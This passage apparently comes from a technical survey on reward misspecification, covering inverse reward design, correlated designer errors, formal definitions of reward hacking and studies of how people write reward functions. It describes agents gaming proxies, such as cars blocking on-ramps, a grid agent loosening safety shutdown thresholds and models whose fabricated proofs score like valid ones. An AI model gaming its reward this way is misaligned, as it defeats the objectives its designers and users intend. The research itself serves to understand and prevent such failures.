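The paper's user studies are among the few tests of a noisy-rational model of proxy selection with human designers. In the first, 30 people recruited online moved sliders to set the reward weights for a robot in five grid worlds, once with a separate reward for each grid and once with a single reward for all five. The researchers showed them the path that a hidden true reward would produce and asked them to find weights that reproduced it. They measured quality by regret, the true reward that the robot lost, on 100 new grids.

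Separate design took less time than joint design and led to lower regret. Participants also found it much easier, giving it an average rating of 5.49, compared with 2.35. Everyone did the separate version first, so practice may have helped them with joint design.

A second study used a simulated robot arm near a table, a vase and a person. Sixty people set four weights, and the researchers varied the order of the two methods. The results were similar. Across both studies, separate design took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret on average.

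Three further studies, each with 80 people, looked at when the advantage holds:

- **Difficulty of each grid.** Separate design reduced regret significantly when many different weights would produce the desired path in each grid. When few would, the reduction was smaller and not significant.
- **Features per grid.** Separate design did better when each grid contained three or four of the five terrain types. With two or all five, the methods performed about equally.
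- **Number of grids.** Separate design led to lower regret with three, five, seven or nine grids, but saved a significant amount of time only with five.

These results show that people can supply useful proxies one environment at a time and that the formula can combine them. They are weaker evidence for the model of the designer. The researchers did not test whether people chose each proxy as often as the softmax rule predicts, or whether a participant who made an error in one grid tended to repeat it in the next. Participants could also see the desired behaviour, which removes one source of shared error, a mistaken idea of what the robot should do.

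The studies would not easily have revealed a failure of independence either. When errors are not independent, the model counts the same evidence several times, which mainly makes the posterior too narrow. The robot planned with the posterior's average, which ignores its width. A robot that planned for the worst case would be affected more, because a posterior that is too narrow leaves out objectives the robot should guard against.

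The researchers also applied inverse reward design to the jointly designed rewards, to check whether the inference alone explained the advantage of separate design. Separate design still led to significantly lower regret. But this comparison treated one reward for five grids as if the participant had chosen it five separate times, and the assumption of independent errors is least plausible in that case.

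### Choosing the questions

Active inverse reward design also combines several choices by one designer, who picks repeatedly from small sets of proxies. Mindermann and colleagues have the system offer the set with the highest expected *information gain*:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\right]$$

H is entropy. The first term measures how uncertain the system is about the designer's answer. The second measures how uncertain it would remain if it knew the true objective, because the designer's choices are noisy. The difference is how much the system can learn about the objective from the answer.

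Suppose the system assigns equal probability to two objectives, sparing the grass and speed, with β = 1. Asking the designer to choose between the dirt and grass proxies has an expected gain of 0.16 bits, out of the one bit needed to identify the objective. A choice between the dirt and idle proxies offers only 0.013 bits, because a designer with either objective would nearly always pick the dirt proxy. A choice between two versions of the dirt proxy offers nothing, because knowing the objective wouldn't help predict the designer's pick. The plane-ticket program's question to Alice was informative because her likely answer depended on how her objective treated overnight flights.

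Searching every possible set would take too long, so the system adds one proxy at a time, choosing the one that raises the gain most. It can also use a *feature question*, in which the designer sets a few weights and the system fixes the rest.

The team tested the method in two simulated domains. In one, a program chose among 100 flights, each described by 20 random features. In the other, a robot moved around a 10-by-10 grid, trying to stay near hot objects and away from cold ones. After each of 20 questions, the team measured regret in 100 new environments. Building sets one proxy at a time worked as well as searching 10,000 random sets. Small sets did better than large ones only after a few questions, because large sets revealed more at first.

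The simulated designers followed the softmax rule with a β of 0.5, the value the system assumed. The program drew each answer independently, so the assumption of independent errors held by construction. The team also assumed that people choose as well from large sets as from small ones, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

One experiment gave the system a false assumption about the objective rather than the designer. The true reward included interactions between features, but the system considered only weighted sums of features. As answers accumulated, the system became confident but still had high regret. Wrongly assuming that errors are independent could do similar harm, because the system would count each repeated error as new confirmation.

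### Choosing the environments

Questions about proxies cannot reveal the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the system therefore proposes new environments. The designer writes a proxy, and the system updates its beliefs about the true objective, then searches for the environment where the next proxy should be most informative. This tends to be an environment where the current proxy fails.

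The designer can respond to a new environment in two ways. In *independent mode*, the designer writes a proxy for that environment only, as in divide-and-conquer design. In *joint mode*, the designer revises the proxy so that it works in every environment seen so far, which is closer to ordinary practice. The system treats each revision as independent of the earlier ones, although designers usually start from the previous version.

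Joint mode also counts the early environments again in every round. Suppose the yard comes first, and the system then adds two environments in which all three proxies do equally well. The designer has no reason to change the dirt proxy, so they submit it three times. The system counts the yard three times and raises the probability of sparing the grass to 0.953, although the designer has made only one relevant decision.

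He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. With simulated designers, the method led to lower regret than proposing random environments or the most crowded ones. Crowding was a poor guide to difficulty. In one proposed environment, the road had only two other cars, but the reward still led the car to crash.

He and Dragan also asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards for the driving behaviour they preferred, over four rounds with each method. This is closer to real design than reproducing a path that someone else has chosen. With no known true objective for comparison, He and Dragan counted violations of seven criteria, such as collisions and driving off the road. The environments proposed by the system led to rewards that produced the fewest violations on average. They also exposed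 faults that the criteria missed, including cars that narrowly avoided a collision. The experiment compared ways of choosing environments, and its results support the system's choices but do not show that the experts' successive errors were independent.

### Proxies that conflict

Multiplying the evidence can give badly wrong results when proxies disagree. Suppose an observer of the yard receives one dirt proxy and one grass proxy, and starts with equal probabilities for all four true objectives. A designer who cares about grass or speed must have chosen one of the two by mistake, while an indifferent designer could easily have chosen both. The observer therefore becomes more confident that the designer is indifferent as β, the designer's assumed reliability, increases. From a starting value of 0.25, the probability of indifference falls to 0.17 at β = 1, but rises to 0.45 at β = 3 and 0.999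 at β = 10.

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, argue that such a conflict is a sign that at least one model of the evidence is wrong, and that the observer should become less certain. Their method simulates the behaviour each proxy produces, repeatedly mixes trajectories from the two in random proportions, and infers a reward that explains each mixture. Each inferred reward leads to a blend of the two behaviours. They prove that following any of these rewards is never worse, by the true objective, than following the worse proxy.

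Suppose a kitchen robot can turn flour into dough, and dough into either cake or toast, but pasta needs the flour itself. One proxy strongly rewards cake, the other strongly rewards toast, and both slightly reward pasta. If one proxy is right, the robot should make dough and then ask the designer which to make. But if each proxy got a different weight wrong, the designer may want neither cake nor toast, and the robot should save the flour for pasta. A variant of the method allows for this by mixing the weights feature by feature, but the robot then gets less done. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also warn that two proxies may agree on something undesirable. Their main method then keeps the shared error because it responds only to disagreement between the proxies.

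### Recent methods

Newer methods tend to ask people to compare behaviours instead of writing several proxies. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with one human-written proxy and learn a correction to it. They compare the behaviour it produces with that of a reference policy, and mainly lower the reward for behaviour that people reject. This needs fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, the preferences in their experiments came from a simulated Bradley–Terry chooser, so the errors were again independent by construction.

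Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, leave noise out of their model. Each answer rules out all the weights inconsistent with it, and the system picks comparisons that cut the remaining region roughly in half. This is efficient if every answer is correct, but a single wrong answer can permanently exclude the true weights.

Some recent studies involve people. *CRED* (2026) designs both the environments and the comparisons. After six questions about a tabletop task, its inferred rewards had a median correlation of 0.97 with the true reward, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants answered ten questions for each of two tasks with a robot carrying a mug. Both studies gave participants the objective in advance, so a participant who misunderstood it could make related errors in every answer. The accuracy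 of the final reward does not distinguish these errors from independent slips.

### When independence is credible

A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit of more evidence. If N numerical estimates have errors with correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. With ρ = 0.5, ten estimates are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two. Proxies are not single numbers, so this is only a rough guide to how much they are worth.

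Models that work separately can still make correlated errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open language models to estimate unfamiliar quantities. Copies of the same model answered without seeing one another's answers, but their errors across questions had a correlation of about 0.91, because they tended to miss the same questions in the same direction. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. Using different models helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on one set of benchmarks and 60% on another. In methods such as the one in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), a language model can supply the comparisons, so one misreading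 of the task could affect them all.

Independent errors are most credible when human designers make small slips, such as setting a slider slightly too high, and start afresh in each environment. Independence is much less credible for omissions, because a designer who never thinks of noise will leave it out of every proxy, and a colleague with the same training may do the same. Proxies revised from earlier code or built from a common template also share errors.

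An observer who suspects a shared cause can include it in the model. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the designer always writes the dirt proxy out of habit, whatever the true objective. Otherwise, the designer chooses each proxy independently by the softmax rule with β = 1.

| Dirt proxies in a row | Probability of sparing the grass, if independent | With a possible habit |
|---|---|---|
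| 1 | 0.731 | 0.688 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.773 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.782 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.560 |

After three dirt proxies, each additional one weakens the case that the designer wants the grass spared. A noisy designer who wanted that would have made an error in about three of ten proxies, so ten dirt proxies in a row look more like habit. The probability of such a habit has to be measured, and the divide-and-conquer studies suggest a way to do it. Each participant wrote several proxies for an objective the researchers knew, so the researchers could check whether the same person made the same error across grids.

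## Rival assumptions about how a proxy is related to the true objective

Noisy-rational models start with a designer and work out the probability that the designer will choose each proxy. Most theories of what happens when a machine optimises a proxy leave out the designer, assume some relation between the proxy and the true objective, and prove what follows. Their conclusions depend on that relation as much as inverse reward design depends on the softmax rule.

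### Any pair of objectives

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, assume nothing about where a proxy comes from. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's expected returns under the true objective and the proxy. The proxy is *unhackable* if no policy has a higher J₂ but a lower J₁ than another policy. Two policies that tie on either return do not make the proxy hackable.

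Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy can also ignore small differences in value and still be unhackable. If the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values them equally reverses none of the true rankings. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen.

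These safe proxies exist because the robot has a short list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot can also randomize among actions in any proportion, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true objective does or rank them all equal. In the yard, suppose the true objective gives 3 for the dirt path, 2 for crossing the grass and 0 for standing still, and a proxy gives 3, 1 and 0. Both put the three policies in the same order, but a robot that tosses a coin between the dirt path and standing still averages 1.5 under each. The proxy therefore ranks the coin toss above crossing the grass, while the true objective ranks it below. To avoid every such reversal, the proxy would have to place the grass exactly two thirds of the way from worst to best.

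Limiting the robot to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic does not help, because those sets still allow small continuous variations. With a finite set of policies, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true objective nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem by adding a condition that excludes, for example, a set of two policies, because a proxy that distinguishes between two policies can only agree with the true objective or reverse it.

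The definition is much stricter than the standard a noisy-rational designer applies. A robot that maximises the 3, 1, 0 proxy takes the dirt path, which is what the designer wants, so the proxy has the highest possible true value even though it is hackable. Skalse and colleagues chose a strict definition because nobody can predict which policies a learning program will pass through on its way to a high score. They acknowledge that it may be too strict. For example, if a dishwashing robot could solve climate change instead of washing dishes, that option would count as a reversal, but the robot is very unlikely to come across it while learning to wash dishes.

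### Proxies that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, assume that the designer cares about more attributes of the world than the proxy can include. Utility rises with every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs among them.

They illustrate this with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best outcome sets each attribute to 5, for a utility of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement raises each of those to about 7.1 and leaves the other two at zero, for a utility of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, utility ended lower than it began whichever two attributes the proxy included.

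The general theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Lowering an omitted attribute frees resources for the attributes in the proxy, so an optimiser keeps lowering it, even after each further reduction harms the designer more than it helps. In the recommendation example, the loss is limited because the system gains nothing by pushing diversity or well-being below zero.

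A noisy-rational model treats omitting an attribute from the proxy as a mistake that designers seldom make if it does obvious damage in the training environment. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, every designer omits some attributes, however careful they are. The two assumptions are compatible, since an observer can limit the choice set to proxies that include only a few attributes and then use the softmax rule to predict which attributes the designer will include.

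Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell advise designers to include in the proxy the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources, and to change the proxy as conditions change. This guarantees improvement as long as the robot moves slowly between updates and never wastes resources. If the robot might destroy a great deal of well-being for a negligible gain in revenue, the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately.

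### Proxies at a known angle

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use an angle to measure how far a proxy is from the true objective. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, so it can be drawn as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. They remove the part of each arrow that no policy can affect, then measure the angle θ between the proxy's arrow and the true objective's arrow. If the angle is zero, the proxy and the true objective rank all policies identically.

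The angle explains why optimising a proxy often helps at first and then does harm, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Each policy corresponds to a point in the same space, whose coordinates give how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat faces. Training moves the policy roughly in the direction of the proxy until it reaches a face, and then along the face. If the angle is below 90 degrees, the true return always rises until the policy reaches a face, but it can fall as the policy moves along the face.

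To find out how common this is, the team drew pairs of random reward functions in small artificial environments and blended each pair to make proxies at various distances from the true objective. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell as optimisation became stronger. This frequency is for randomly generated rewards, not for rewards written by designers.

If a designer knows an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true objective, training can stop before the return on any true objective within that limit starts to fall. Training stops when the proxy return gained per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector. In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall in true return, but it also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. If the real angle is larger than the designer believed, the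 guarantee no longer holds.

The angle between a proxy and the true objective doesn't reflect how a designer would come to make an error. Two proxies can be at the same angle from the true objective even though only one sends the robot the wrong way in the training environment. The softmax rule makes that proxy much less probable than the other.

### Proxies that fit familiar behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, come closer to describing how designers work. They argue that designers usually imagine a range of behaviour and write a reward that captures the objective within it. Formally, they require a correlation r > 0 between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that a *base policy* visits. Elsewhere the two can differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy achieves a lower true return than the base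 policy.

One of their examples is a traffic simulator with a few autonomous cars among many human drivers. The true objective is to keep total commuting time low, and the proxy is average speed. When everyone drives as people normally do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But autonomous cars trained on the proxy block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. The true reward falls from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380.

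Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true return of any policy that stays among the states and actions the base policy visits. The limit falls as the policy's visits diverge from the base policy's, so they penalise that divergence during training. With the best penalty they tried, the true reward in the traffic simulator was about −1,150, better than the base policy's. They found the same pattern of correlation followed by collapse in a small grid world and in simulations of a pandemic, insulin treatment and language-model training. Several of these were already known examples of reward hacking, so the results support the definition but do not show how often correlated proxies fail.

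Laidlaw and colleagues' account and inverse reward design both tie the proxy to situations the designer had in mind. In the first, the designer checks that the proxy gives sensible scores to ordinary driving. In inverse reward design, the designer foresees what the cars will do once they optimise the proxy, and so would notice the blocked ramps if they appeared in the training environment. In that case, optimising average speed would produce a very low true value, so under the softmax rule the designer would rarely choose it, even though it is a good proxy by the correlation standard.

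Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the correlation but prepare for the worst true objective that is consistent with it. Scale both rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, and let x be the amount by which a new policy raises the average proxy reward. The smallest possible change in the true reward is then

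$$r x - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - x^2}$$

where χ² measures how far the new policy's visits depart from the base policy's. For a policy with x = 1 and χ² = 2, the true reward must rise by at least 0.46 if r is 0.9, but it could fall by 0.37 if r is 0.5. The formula covers only policies that stay where the base policy sometimes goes. Anywhere else, the correlation says nothing about the true reward, so the worst case is as bad as anyone cares to imagine.

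### When the average and the worst case disagree

Optimising a proxy can look safe or dangerous depending only on whether the observer considers the average true objective or the worst one. Suppose the proxy rewards the robot in the yard only for speed. Moving faster saves time worth 3 points to the designer, but it also has four side effects that the proxy ignores. Each side effect is worth either +1 or −1 to the designer, and the observer doesn't know which.

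There are 16 possible combinations. If all four side effects are bad, moving faster costs the designer 1 point. In the other 15 cases the designer gains between 1 and 7 points. The verdict depends on how the observer thinks the proxy arose:

| Assumption about the proxy | Result of moving faster |
|---|---|
| Its errors are the worst possible | A loss of 1 point |
| Its errors are random | An average gain of 3 points, with a 6.3% chance of a loss |
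| A noisy designer (β = 1) saw the side effects and chose it over a proxy that keeps the robot slow | An average gain of 3.4 points, with a 1.9% chance of a loss |

The last row is more favourable because a designer who disliked all four side effects would probably have chosen the slower robot. If the side effects occur only in the deployment environment, as lava did for Alice, the chance of a loss returns to 6.3%.

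The argument for averaging is that caution can mean giving up larger expected gains. An observer who always prepares for the worst would keep the robot slow and forgo 3 points on average to avoid a 1-in-16 chance of losing 1 point. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule has the same drawback. Just past the point where it halts training, almost surely only one of the possible true objectives starts to fall, while most of the others are still rising.

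The case for preparing for the worst is that optimisation searches for high proxy scores rather than sampling at random, and some of the highest scores are high because the proxy is wrong. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. If a language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score, a larger n makes it more likely that the winning score is an overestimate.

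Khalaf and colleagues study the expected true reward as n grows and prove that, under common conditions, it changes direction at most once. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their theorem therefore allows steady improvement, although they describe reward hacking as inevitable for such methods.

Averaging is therefore reasonable when an observer knows how the errors arise and how the search selects among them. Worst-case analysis is safer when the observer knows neither, or when one failure would be intolerable. Liu and colleagues make that argument for safety-critical systems whose designers derived the proxy from limited or noisy data. A noisy-rational model supplies some of the missing probabilities, but only for errors that the designer had a chance to see.

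### Proxies limited by information

A proxy can also fall short because the designer can communicate only a limited amount. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) state this idea informally as the *proxy compression hypothesis* in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Human aims have many dimensions but a reward is a single number, so very different behaviours, such as giving a valid proof and giving a fabricated one, can receive the same score.

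Marklund and colleagues give a mathematical version in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. The designer sends a message about the true objective, and the agent, which knows its environment perfectly, builds a proxy from the message and maximises it. The *mutual information* between the true objective and the proxy measures, in bits, how much the proxy reveals about the objective, and it cannot exceed the length of the message.

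Their definition of catastrophe rests on a comparison between two kinds of ignorance. An untrained robot that moves its joints at random falls over and does little harm. A superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary objective rearranges the world to suit it, which is probably disastrous. An outcome counts as catastrophic if its value is below a threshold V† that lies between these two levels. To stay above the threshold, the proxy needs at least this much information about the true objective:

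$$I(r^*; \tilde r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\, D(V^\dagger, \varepsilon)$$

Here ε is slightly more than the value of pursuing an arbitrary objective, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different a coin with probability V† of heads is from one with probability ε. The quantity p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. With V† = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. The factor of a million arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, and so has to identify about a million safe ones in case most turn out to be impossible.

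This result holds even for a designer who makes no mistakes and always picks the best proxy that a message of a given length can convey, so raising β would not help. The 2.3 million bits come to about 290 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph, but Marklund and colleagues suggest that a real coding agent would need millions or billions of terabytes, because describing even one safe outcome might take terabytes. Since D grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, a D of even one terabyte would require an ε of about one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

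The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, although designers rely on similar outcomes having similar values. An extended version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of outcomes. The requirement stays just as large if all the outcomes in a group tend to be possible or impossible together. The paper describes this condition as natural but does not prove that it holds. The paper also shows that a sufficiently limited agent can do better than random behaviour with very little information, so the danger it describes is specific to highly capable agents.

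### Designers who test and revise

Inverse reward design and the information model make opposite assumptions about whether a proxy reflects the environment. In inverse reward design, a different training environment could have led to a different proxy. Marklund and colleagues assume that, once the true objective is given, the proxy is independent of the true environment:

$$\tilde r \perp \rho^* \mid r^*$$

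where ρ* is the environment. A designer who tests a proxy in the place where the machine will work, and then revises it, violates this assumption. Consider their example of an agent that manages an energy grid and earns reward for avoiding outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. A designer who sees this in a trial can add a penalty for changing the thresholds. The revised proxy now reflects a fact about the environment, namely that the agent can change them.

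Such facts can greatly reduce the information that a safe proxy needs. In the numerical example, a designer who knew which outcomes were possible would not have to prepare for a million alternatives. The factor of 1/p would drop out, and the lower limit would fall from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. The theorem therefore does not apply to a designer who can test thoroughly in the real environment. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can fix any failure they find, but argue that too many failures are possible to find them all in advance. They recommend updating the proxy while the agent works, which their theorem does not cover.

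In inverse reward design, each test adds to the training environment, so the revised proxy is evidence about more situations, as long as the observer has a record of the tests. However, tests on a weak agent may not reveal what a stronger one will find. For example, if a grid controller never discovered the thresholds, its designer would have no reason to protect them.

If the tests have nothing in common with the deployment environment, the two assumptions agree, because the designer has learned nothing about that environment. In practice, the tests usually cover some of the situations the machine will meet, and independence is a reasonable approximation only for the situations the designer never tested.

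Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues correct a human-written proxy by comparing behaviours. They prove that, under their assumptions, the best policy for the corrected proxy never achieves a lower true return than a reference policy. The corrected proxy is therefore not hackable under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, but it may still be hackable under Skalse and colleagues' stricter one, because it can rank other pairs of policies in the wrong order.

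### Proxies that reward means as ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, examine an error with a definite direction. People want some things for their own sake and others only because they lead to something better. A proxy *conflates* the two if, apart from its scale and starting point, it is a mixture of the true reward r and the long-run value V of being in each state:

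$$\tilde r = (1 - \kappa)\, r + \kappa V$$

V is the total future reward, relative to the long-run average, that someone in that state can expect under the best policy. The degree of conflation, κ, is above 0 and at most 1.

Their example has three states, with rewards of 0, −1 and a large number M. These could represent ordinary life at home, a queue at an airport and a holiday. The agent can reach the holiday only through the queue. It can stay in the queue as long as it likes, but a holiday lasts one step and then the agent returns home, where it rarely gets the chance to leave again.

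Suppose the holiday is worth 100 and the chance to leave home comes up on 1% of steps. The best policy takes every chance to travel and earns about 0.97 per step. The queue has a reward of −1 but a long-run value of about 95, because a holiday comes next. If κ is only 0.03, the proxy gives about 1.9 for each step in the queue, while continuing to travel averages 0.94 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays in the queue forever and earns −1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, has this effect if the final reward is large enough and the chance to pursue it is rare enough.

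Conflation can arise when designers deliberately reward intermediate steps to speed up learning. It can also arise when a program learns a reward from people's choices between clips, because people consider what is likely to happen after a clip ends, while the standard Bradley–Terry method counts only the rewards within it. Marklund and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons between single steps from the same state, the method can recover V instead of r, in which case the agent treats every means as an end.

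The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their exact definition is probably too narrow for real proxies. They expect similar failures wherever highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and unpleasant but promising states are easy to stay in.

Under the softmax rule, designers would rarely choose such a proxy if it made an agent queue forever in the training environment, because that behavior has such low true value. But designers who score states by how promising they look, without working out what an agent will do with the scores, could choose it routinely. Their errors would all be in the same direction, so an observer who assumed the errors were random would wrongly infer that the designers liked queueing at airports.

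## What people do when they choose a proxy

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned experiments with people to test their model of designers' errors. No published study appears to have estimated β from reward functions that real designers wrote, or to have compared the softmax rule with a rival model on such choices. But several studies have recorded how people choose proxies, and each tests part of the model.

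*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that β cannot be identified without a known reward function to calibrate it against. To estimate β, researchers therefore need to know the designers' true objective. They can assign people an objective, as in the user studies in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, but those studies measured how well the resulting robots behaved, not how often people chose each proxy.

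### Choosing a message for a tourist

The closest thing to an estimate comes from *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), in which 99 people acted as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. The guides knew how a mushroom's colour and pattern determined its value, but the tourists did not. For each tourist, the guide chose one of 25 messages. Each message was either an instruction to pick a particular mushroom or a description that gave the value of one feature, such as +1 for spots. The team treated the messages as proxies and modelled the guides' choices with the softmax rule, taking a message's value to be the reward a tourist would collect by following it literally.

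The team tried values of β from 1 to 10 and chose 3 because a simulated tourist inferred the mushrooms' worth most accurately when it assumed that value. This may not be the β that best predicts the guides' 2,772 choices. Milli and Dragan had already shown, for learning from demonstrations, that a model can predict people better without leading to better inferences. The chosen value also depends on the experiment's reward scale, so it can't be used to estimate the β of someone designing a reward for a robot.

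The guides did respond to value. Some tourists would visit only the patch of mushrooms that the guide could see, while others would go on to one or three unseen patches. Guides mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to the rest. The model predicts this, because an instruction to pick a certain mushroom is no use where that mushroom doesn't grow. The researchers controlled which situations each guide had in mind, so this is good evidence that people fit a proxy to the situations they have in mind.

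An observer interpreting the proxy then has to know what the situations were. A simulated tourist who took the messages literally earned an average of 0.79 in future patches. Tourists who assumed that every guide was planning for the same number of patches earned 0.83 or 0.91, depending on the number they assumed. A tourist who inferred both the number and the mushrooms' values from the message earned 0.94. This was slightly more than a tourist who knew the true number earned, which suggests that the guides did not follow the model exactly.

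The guides regularly chose the true message even when a literal tourist would have done better after hearing an exaggeration, such as that spots are worth +2 when they are really worth +1. This was a consistent departure from the softmax rule, which allows for people who sometimes pick a less valuable message by accident, but not for people who prefer honest ones. A designer with the same preference would write down the weights that seem right, even if other weights would make the machine behave better.

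### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 experts write reward functions from scratch. All had research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning, and most were graduate students. Each spent an hour on a version of the food-and-water grid that Singh, Lewis and Barto used, where an agent cannot eat while thirsty. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. The true objective is again the number of steps without hunger, out of 200.

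The experts chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and a reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. They had to train at least three agents before submitting their best design, and the ten whose agents scored highest would receive a $10 bonus.

The team knew the true objective, so they could check whether each reward function was *valid*, meaning that an agent optimising it would score as well on the true objective as an agent optimising that objective directly. Of the submitted reward functions, 83% were valid with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 47% were valid with them in opposite corners. Most of the experts failed to produce a reward function that worked in every layout, even though they knew the objective exactly and had only four numbers to set.

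Almost all of the designers (97%) also rewarded or penalised something besides hunger, a practice called *reward shaping*. Booth and colleagues note that this was unnecessary, because every available algorithm could learn from the true objective alone. Shaping may still have been reasonable, since the bonus depended on the agent's total score and shaping can help an agent learn faster. But it can also change which behaviour is best.

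One participant, P25, submitted a reward function after reasoning that the best state is to be neither hungry nor thirsty, the worst is to be both, and being free of thirst is better than being free of hunger.

| State of the agent | P25's reward | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 | 0 |
| Only hungry | 0.3 | 0 |
| Only thirsty | −0.35 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward function is to stand at the water and drink forever, which leaves the agent always hungry, with a true score of zero. This happens even though the function's ranking of states looks sensible, apart from the two in the middle.

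A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that drinking on every step keeps thirst away completely, so an agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 per step. On the smaller of the team's two grids, food can be as far as nine steps from the water. On a successful trip of that length, the agent earns 2.7 over the nine steps to the food, when it is hungry but not thirsty. It then eats for ten steps on average before thirst returns, earning 1 on each of the first nine and losing 0.35 on the last. It loses 9 over the nine steps back, when it is both hungry and thirsty, and earns 0.3 from its first drink. The total is 2.65 over 29 steps, or 0.09 per step, which is less than the 0.3 per step it would earn by staying at the water.

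Most trips go worse than this, because the agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty before it can eat, in which case it has to turn back. Looking for food earns an average of −0.08 per step when these failed trips are included. Lowering the 0.3 to zero would not fix this, because the thirsty walk home would still cancel everything the agent gained by eating.

When the food is only three steps from the water, the same calculation gives 0.32 per step for an agent that goes to eat and 0.3 for one that stays and drinks, so the reward function narrowly works. P25's mistake is the same in both layouts, but it changes the agent's behaviour only when the walk is long.

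### What designers can foresee

Designers mostly learn how a machine will behave under a proxy by running it, whereas inverse reward design assumes they can foresee its behavior. In a survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts by Booth and colleagues, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. Knox and colleagues asked the teams behind published research on autonomous driving how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight that answered had used trial and error. These teams typically started with a weighted sum of features, trained a car, and adjusted the weights or features by hand until they were satisfied with how the car drove.

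Experts in the hungry-agent experiment tried an average of 4.1 different reward functions. For their simulations, Booth and colleagues allowed each of the four rewards to take only nine values and discarded obviously wrong combinations. This still left 5,196 reward functions, and a noisy-rational model with that choice set would treat the expert as having considered all 5,196.

Some experts did reason about reward functions they had not tried. About half pointed out a specific error before making a change. One realised, for example, that a heavy penalty for being hungry and thirsty would discourage the agent from leaving the water, because it would incur that penalty on the way back. This is the right way to think about the problem, and it would have prevented P25's mistake.

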